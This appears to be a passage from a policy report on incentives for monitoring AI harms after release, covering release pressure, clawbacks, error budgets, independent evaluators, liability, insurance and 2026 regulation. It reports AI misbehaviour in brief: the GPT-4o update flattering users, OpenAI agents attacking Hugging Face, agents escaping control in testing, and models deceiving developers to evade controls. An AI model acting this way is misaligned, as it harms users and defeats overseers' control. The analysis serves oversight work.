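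The A/B tests could not have provided an independent check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge whether it had improved. An update that earned approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing. The A/B tests also tracked side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", though OpenAI did not specify which patterns or how much they counted. If they included how often people returned, that measure would have had the same weakness, because people who enjoy flattery may return more often.

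In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' judgement and the A/B results are good.
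- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That seems right for this release, but one case cannot show that testers are usually the better guide. They may have felt similar unease about earlier updates that turned out well, and OpenAI has not published how often that happened. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk and had no test for it. With such a test, it would not have had to weigh its testers' vague unease against favourable results.

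### Competitive pressure on monitoring

The GPT-4o case concerns one company, but people across the industry describe similar pressures. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that some AI companies keep a "move fast and break things" attitude even in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. They also said developers and deployers have too few requirements or incentives to consider harm to the people their systems affect. One paper in the accompanying review describes a "race to the bottom", in which companies compete for market share and users' attention.

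Participants named two ways in which measurement can go wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being informative once people try to control it. For example, if the tutor's developer rewards staff for keeping the number of reported faults low, staff may make faults harder to report. The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where data are easy to find. A developer has millions of thumbs-up ratings but may have no record of how pupils do without the tutor, so it studies the ratings.

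Companies also have little reason to publish what they find. Workshop participants said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Sharing information can expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. One participant asked how far anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance when they so often fail to comply.

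These are the opinions of practitioners and researchers. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often competition led anyone to cut monitoring, but a reviewer can still use the opinions as a list of pressures to ask about.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Drug regulation offers larger-scale evidence on whether pressure to meet a visible target leads to later harm. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year introduced them, along with fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. The agency has six months to review the most urgently needed drugs and, since 1997, has had ten months for most others. When the FDA misses a deadline, everyone can see it at once and the agency may lose resources, but a poor decision may take years to discover.

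In a 2008 study, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that FDA drug approvals clustered just before review deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the findings, and papers published in 2008 and 2017 challenged their robustness.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period and again found a surge of drug approvals before deadlines, with higher rates of withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts among those drugs. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested one reason, which is that the agency may have less time near a deadline for final discussions, including how to warn doctors and patients about risks.

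The FDA did not decide at random which drugs to approve near a deadline, so those drugs may have differed in other ways. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. They also noted that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients benefit enough from getting new drugs sooner.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates with no legal significance. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asian countries. Drugs approved just before these dates had significantly more reported side effects, including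 hospitalisations and deaths.

The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. The December surge was larger in years when an agency had approved few drugs in earlier months, and the drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported side effects. The results held after the researchers adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority status. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach tired reviewers at the end of the year.

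Reports of side effects have the same weaknesses as reports of AI incidents, and popular drugs attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they describe this as a rough calculation, and it leaves out the patients who benefited. If regulators are normally too cautious, faster reviews could even improve public health.

The drug studies make a link between rushed reviews and later harm plausible, but the 2008 results are disputed, which is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the link. Nobody has published a similar analysis for AI. A large developer could do one with its own records by comparing later faults in versions it approved just before a launch date with those in versions it approved at other times.

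### When short-term measures do no harm

Most products need short-term measures, and many of these measures cause no trouble. A reviewer can worry less about one in the following cases.

**The harm shows quickly.** When a new filter blocks ordinary homework questions, approval falls the same day, so a short-term measurement detects the harm. This is probably one reason short and long experiments at companies such as Netflix usually lead to the same decision.

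**The organisation can easily reverse the harm.** If a new layout confuses pupils, the developer can restore the old one and little is lost. The GPT-4o update only partly met this condition, because OpenAI could replace the model within about a day but could not undo any impulsive decisions users had already made.

**Safety improves along with the measure.** In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative when doing more of one task makes the other easier. Rewarding the measured task then increases both. Suppose the tutor's engineers earn a bonus for shorter release times and automate their tests to meet the target. They can then release faster and run more safety checks. The same bonus would reduce safety if they skipped tests instead, so the reviewer has to find out how they met the target.

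A short-term measure can stop tracking the long-term outcome it stands for. For example, pupils' approval of an AI tutor stops rising with their learning once they approve of it for doing their work. Developers should therefore keep checking the measure against a later outcome, particularly after they start rewarding staff for raising the score.

### Warning signs a reviewer can check

A reviewer usually cannot observe how staff divide their time, but can look for signs of this in an organisation's records. Each sign in the table may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask for more evidence.

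| Warning sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test has never blocked a release | Whether the test fails a version known to be unsafe | Staff fix faults before the formal test |
| Repairs are overdue | The number of faults past their deadline, by severity | A new test has just found many old faults |
| Urgent faults take up a growing share of staff time | Hours spent on emergencies and on planned maintenance over the past year | One unusually large incident |
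| Approvals cluster before launch dates or the end of a quarter | Whether those releases had more faults later | Customers need updates by a fixed date |
| Good metrics repeatedly overrule testers' concerns | Written objections, the decisions that followed and the eventual outcomes | Most objections concerned style |
| The developer trains and tests the system on the same measure | Whether a separate test covers the harm | The harm is already visible in the measure |
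| A team reports no incidents | Whether a random sample of its records contains any | Few people use the system |

If a test has never blocked a release, it may be because none of the candidates was bad. Suppose 1 candidate in 10 should fail. A perfect test would still pass 20 candidates in a row 12% of the time, and 30 in a row 4% of the time. The reviewer can run the test on a version the developer has already withdrawn for the kind of fault the test is meant to detect, instead of waiting for more releases. If that version passes, the test would not have prevented the earlier mistake. If it fails, the reviewer should ask who has the authority to stop a release and whether anyone has ever ignored a failed result.

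To check for clustering, the reviewer can compare approval dates with an even spread, which would put about 15% of approvals in the last two weeks of a 13-week quarter. If those weeks contain 40%, the reviewer should compare later rollbacks and urgent fixes for those releases with the rest. A small developer may have too few releases for a reliable comparison, but the reviewer can still read the records of the most hurried ones to see which checks staff shortened or skipped.

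The reviewer needs both the number and the percentage of repairs that are overdue. Suppose 5 of the tutor's 20 open faults are overdue in January and 15 of 100 are overdue in June. The percentage has fallen from 25% to 15%, but the number of overdue repairs has tripled. The reviewer should also check a random sample of closed reports to confirm that the faults were fixed, because staff who have to reduce the backlog can close a report without repairing anything.

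## Using pay, liability and law to reward long-run safety

If a reviewer finds that the tutor's developer has put off its test updates for months to meet release dates, saying so will change little if staff still earn more by putting them off. Companies can use pay and vetoes to change what staff gain, and customers, courts and governments can change what the company gains. All of these remedies are weaker when harms appear late, because the reward or penalty may come before the harm is visible, and it may be impossible to trace the harm to a decision.

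### Holding back pay

A company can hold back part of a bonus and cancel it if a release turns out badly, or pay the bonus and reserve the right to reclaim it (a clawback). The holding period has to match how long harms take to appear. If that time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 180 days, holding pay for a year covers about 87% of harms, while holding it for a month covers about 15%.

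If users join evenly over the first year instead of all starting on release day, only 57% of the harms to them are visible by the end of that year. A two-year hold would cover about 94%.

The company must also be able to trace the harm. Suppose an engineer has a $50,000 bonus at stake, and skipping a safety check adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a late harm. If the company can trace half of such harms, skipping the check costs the engineer an average of about $2,200 with a one-year hold (50,000 × 0.10 × 0.87 × 0.5) and about $380 with a one-month hold. If finishing early is worth $1,000 to the engineer, only the one-year hold would deter skipping the check.

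The evidence from finance is mixed. Wells Fargo staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In 2017 the board took back about $75 million from two former executives, on top of pay it had already cancelled. A company can therefore recover pay for old decisions, but the Wells Fargo board did so years after the practice began and only after a public scandal.

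Managers can also switch to behaviour that the clawback does not cover. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in a 2015 paper that managers at US companies that had adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts manipulated the accounts less but relied more on real cuts, such as lower research spending, to reach their earnings targets. A clawback triggered only by reported incidents could similarly lead an AI developer's staff to neglect harms that nobody reports.

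Holding back bonuses for longer can backfire. In a 2022 economic model of bank pay by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, strict deferral rules make careful work more expensive to reward, so banks reward less of it. Staff can also escape a hold if a new employer compensates them for the bonus they give up, a practice British bank regulators restricted in 2017.

Holding back pay gives staff a reason to hide a harm until they are paid. The tutor's developer should therefore have someone outside the team measure the harm, and reduce the penalty for people who report their own mistakes early. It should apply the hold most strongly to the managers who set release dates, since an engineer may have had little choice about skipping the check.

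### Error budgets

An error budget is an agreed amount of failure over a fixed period. A team that uses up its budget must stop releasing new features and work on reliability. Google's engineers popularised the idea for online services. Under their published example policy, the budget covers the previous four weeks, and teams can still release urgent repairs and security fixes during a stop.

The tutor's 20,000 pupils each have three conversations with it a week. It normally gives one wrong solution per 1,000 conversations, which comes to 60 a week, or 240 in four weeks. The developer and the district agree on a four-week limit of 360, which leaves 120 for mistakes caused by new releases. In the table, two faulty updates each double the error rate for a week.

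| Week | What happened | Wrong solutions | Total over four weeks | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal use | 60 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | First faulty update | 120 | 300 | 60 |
| 3 | Normal use | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| 4 | Second faulty update | 120 | 360 | 0 |
| 5 | Releases stopped | 60 | 360 | 0 |
| 6 | Releases stopped | 60 | 300 | 60 |

Neither fault alone would have stopped releases, but together they delayed the team by two weeks. A team that wants to release often therefore has its own reason to test well.

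The budget should cover only failures that are tolerable in small numbers. If the district counted dangerous answers in the same budget, the team's 120 spare failures could all be dangerous answers. Dangerous answers need a separate rule, such as the release schedule's pause after a single one.

An ordinary error budget also misses slow harms, because pupils can lose skills even when every solution the tutor gives is correct. The district could add a second budget based on the monthly quiz that pupils take without the tutor, and stop new features if pupils on the new version fall too far behind the holdback group. With 40 classes held back and a standard deviation of 15 points in marks, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, so a limit of one point would stop many harmless releases. The district would do better to set the limit at two or three points, or to average several quizzes.

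Teams can cheat by calling a feature an urgent fix, narrowing the definition of a failure, or persuading managers to raise the limit when it starts to constrain them. The district should have to agree to any change in the limit, and someone outside the team should count the failures. Support for error budgets comes from engineering practice, and there is little controlled evidence that they prevent harm, even for ordinary online services.

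### Safety staff who can stop a release

OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A company can require a named safety officer to approve each release in writing, and allow only the board to overrule a refusal, with its reasons on record. The officer's bonus should not depend on release dates.

A veto does little good if people can be fired for using it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

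The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

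Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Whichever account is right, staff who work with outside evaluators need written rules on what they may share, and someone other than their managers should review a dismissal before it takes effect.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. It also would not cover a warning that pupils are slowly losing skills, because that harm is not catastrophic under the law's definition.

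### Independent evaluators

Evaluators have a reason to please the company that chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to remove that reason in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the 473 factories in the trial, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

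Someone can check a pollution reading against the correct value within the same week, which is rarely possible for an AI system's long-run effects. Paying evaluators from a shared fund transfers more easily. If 50 districts each contributed $4,000 a year, the fund would have $200,000 a year to hire an evaluator whom the tutor's developer had not chosen. The contract should guarantee the evaluator access before and after release, and the right to publish without the developer's approval.

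*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for assessing both how an organisation builds and runs an AI system and the results. Assessors interview everyone from managers to affected people, score the system against a list of good practices and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The process revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers did not test whether better scores lead to less harm, and they call for long-term studies.

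Their definition of a third party is also loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify. A district should ask for an evaluator who is independent of the whole company.

Access alone does not guarantee useful results, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A developer can admit evaluators but limit them to questions they can answer in a short visit. Research can also omit longer-term questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable.

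### Approvals that expire

Most approvals continue until someone finds a reason to withdraw them. If an approval expires on a set date instead, the developer loses permission when the evidence is missing or late. The district could approve the tutor until 31 January and renew the approval only after seeing the autumn's quiz results.

Other industries periodically review their safety cases, which set out an argument and evidence that something is safe. British operators of offshore oil and gas installations must review theirs thoroughly at least every five years, and nuclear sites usually do so every ten. Those intervals are too long for AI models that developers replace within months. An AI safety case should expire after a fixed time, a large increase in use or a significant change to the system, whichever comes first.

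Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how long an approval should last. After 90 days without a serious failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another 30 days without one is 90/120, or 75%. The chance of another year without one is about 20%. Early approvals should therefore be short, and later ones can be longer if there are still no serious failures and the system changes little.

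Renewing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only a few years old, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence gathered since the last renewal and independently check a sample of it.

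Refusing renewal also becomes harder as people come to depend on a system. If 20,000 pupils have coursework in the tutor, the district will be tempted to grant one extension after another. The district can make a refusal credible by keeping the old version ready to use.

Certificates under the EU's AI Act expire after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk systems. But they are issued only when an outside body assesses the system. Providers of educational AI assess their own systems, so an AI tutor would have no certificate to renew.

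### Conditional approval

The FDA's accelerated approval relies on surrogate outcomes and requires the drug company to run a later trial to confirm the benefit. The same approach could apply to AI. For example, a school district could allow the AI tutor in some schools on the basis of early quiz marks, provided that the developer completes a year-long study of learning.

Companies in the drug programme often miss such deadlines. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, in some cases by several years. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and trials can be harder to fill because patients can get the drug from a doctor.

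Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. It also requires progress reports every 180 days and speeds up withdrawal.

AI developers could also avoid the condition by replacing the model before the study ended and arguing that its results no longer mattered. The condition should therefore apply to the product, and the study should continue through updates, as a holdback comparison would. The district should also make the approval lapse automatically if the results are late, so that nobody has to win an argument to end it.

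### Liability for harms that are hard to trace

If a developer has to pay for the harm its system causes, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm. But it will weight the cost by the chance that someone notices the harm, proves its cause, and sues while the developer can still pay. Preventing a $10 million loss is worth $7 million to the developer if a successful claim is 70% likely, but only $500,000 if it is 5% likely.

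Every individual claim can fail because claimants must prove what caused their harm. In the earlier example, 1% of pupils would fall behind anyway, and the tutor raises this to 1.1%. Among 20,000 pupils, 220 fall behind, 20 of them because of the tutor. If nothing else distinguishes these pupils, the chance that the tutor harmed any particular one is 20 in 220, or 9%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 220 would lose and the developer would pay nothing. Claims based on statistics alone could pass that threshold only if the tutor more than doubled the risk.

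Courts have sometimes worked around such problems. DES, a drug once given to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later, when few of those daughters could prove which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed a claimant to sue the manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share. A similar rule for the tutor could give each of the 220 pupils 9% of their loss. The total would be right, although 200 of them would be compensated for harm the tutor did not cause.

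Proportional payment depends on good evidence about the size of the effect, which usually comes from the developer's own studies, and fear of liability may discourage the developer from running them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence. The directive applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a pupil's poor exam results. Claims usually expire after ten years, but people whose injuries take longer to appear have up to 25.

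### Insurance

Insurance can make a loss that is years away affect a developer's budget this year. An insurer that expects to pay for a system's failures can charge the developer more for poor monitoring or refuse coverage. But the insurer needs enough past claims to set a price, and few exist for AI harms that develop slowly.

Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the tutor's developer buys such a policy only for the year of release, and a harm leads to claims three years later, the insurer pays nothing, so it has little reason to worry about harms that appear late. A customer can require the developer to keep its cover for several years after the product closes.

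Insurers have moved both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can cover losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. The policy could cover harm from drift if the customer has recorded the original performance. It would not cover harm from dependence on a system that works as promised.

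### The suits by California and Florida

Two state lawsuits against OpenAI show the difference between sudden and slow harms. California sued after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The case moved quickly. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and California served a subpoena on 30 September as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. The incident had a known victim and a clear start and end, and there were records of what the agents had done.

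California's suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

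California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the old ones. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, and having to change its practices and give up profits could affect OpenAI much more.

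Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, concerns slower harms. The state alleges that ChatGPT creates a high risk of behavioural addiction and cognitive decline, as well as self-harm and violence (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

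Florida would need long-term comparisons to prove that ChatGPT caused cognitive decline, and very few exist. The claim of deceptive practices may be easier to prove, because it can rest on what the company knew and what it told the public. That gives developers a reason to be careful about what they promise, but they could respond by promising less without changing the product.

### Legal duties after release

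The table compares the main duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Sudden incidents | Slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must report serious ones | Providers must monitor performance for the system's lifetime |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced general-purpose models | In use by the companies that signed it | Reports due within 2 to 15 days | Covered if they amount to a systemic risk |
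| California's SB 53, frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Reports due within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly not covered |
| US rules for AI medical devices | In force | Reports usually due within 30 days | Covered if someone links an injury to the device or the FDA orders a study |

**The EU AI Act** imposes the broadest duty, requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). An AI tutor would be high-risk if it evaluates what pupils have learned, for example to decide what to teach them next. The data can come from the organisations that use the system, so a school's quiz results could count.

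Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 72 among the postponed parts of the Act, so the monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until then the monitoring duty has no systems to cover, so in practice it probably starts on the later dates. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

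Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to release early and then describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The EU's AI Office will usually supervise cases where one company makes both the model and the system. The office can inspect the company's premises, order it to keep data, and impose daily penalties until it complies. It has five years to act after a continuing breach ends, which is long enough to cover many harms that appear late. The separate duty to report serious incidents helps less, because it applies only once the provider finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident.

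**The EU Code of Practice** is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine providers of such models since August 2026. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report's safety argument no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

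The six-month rule has an exception for models whose abilities, tendencies and tool use have not changed. That makes sense for most technical risks, but users can become more dependent on a model even if it stays the same. The Code also requires monitoring after release and free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators. It mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so it probably would not cover a gradual loss of mathematical skill.

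SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models, normally every three months. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

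Even some sudden incidents fall outside the law's reporting rule. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only under another category. That category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

**US medical device rules** require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if urgent action is necessary. For some devices, the FDA can also order up to three years of surveillance, or longer if the manufacturer agrees. This surveillance could reveal a slow loss of doctors' skill, but only if the FDA orders it.

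Manufacturers of AI devices can also get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including how they will test each one, and then make those changes without a new application. The plan addresses drift from planned updates, but it does not by itself require anyone to study how doctors or patients change.

### Developers' own risk reports

Some developers have promised regular reports beyond what the law requires. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties its safety reports mainly to new models and their abilities. A fixed schedule is better for slow harms, because a report tied to a release describes the model when people have the least experience with it.

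Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic's revised framework drops an earlier pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. A customer can make a safety promise harder to abandon by copying it into a contract.

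The district could require the tutor's developer to report every January and June. Each report should show the previous report's forecasts beside the actual results, cover older versions that pupils still use, and list any overdue studies. If the January report predicted that pupils on the new version would score within one point of the holdback group, the June report would have to give the actual gap. The district could withhold part of the developer's fee until the June report arrived.
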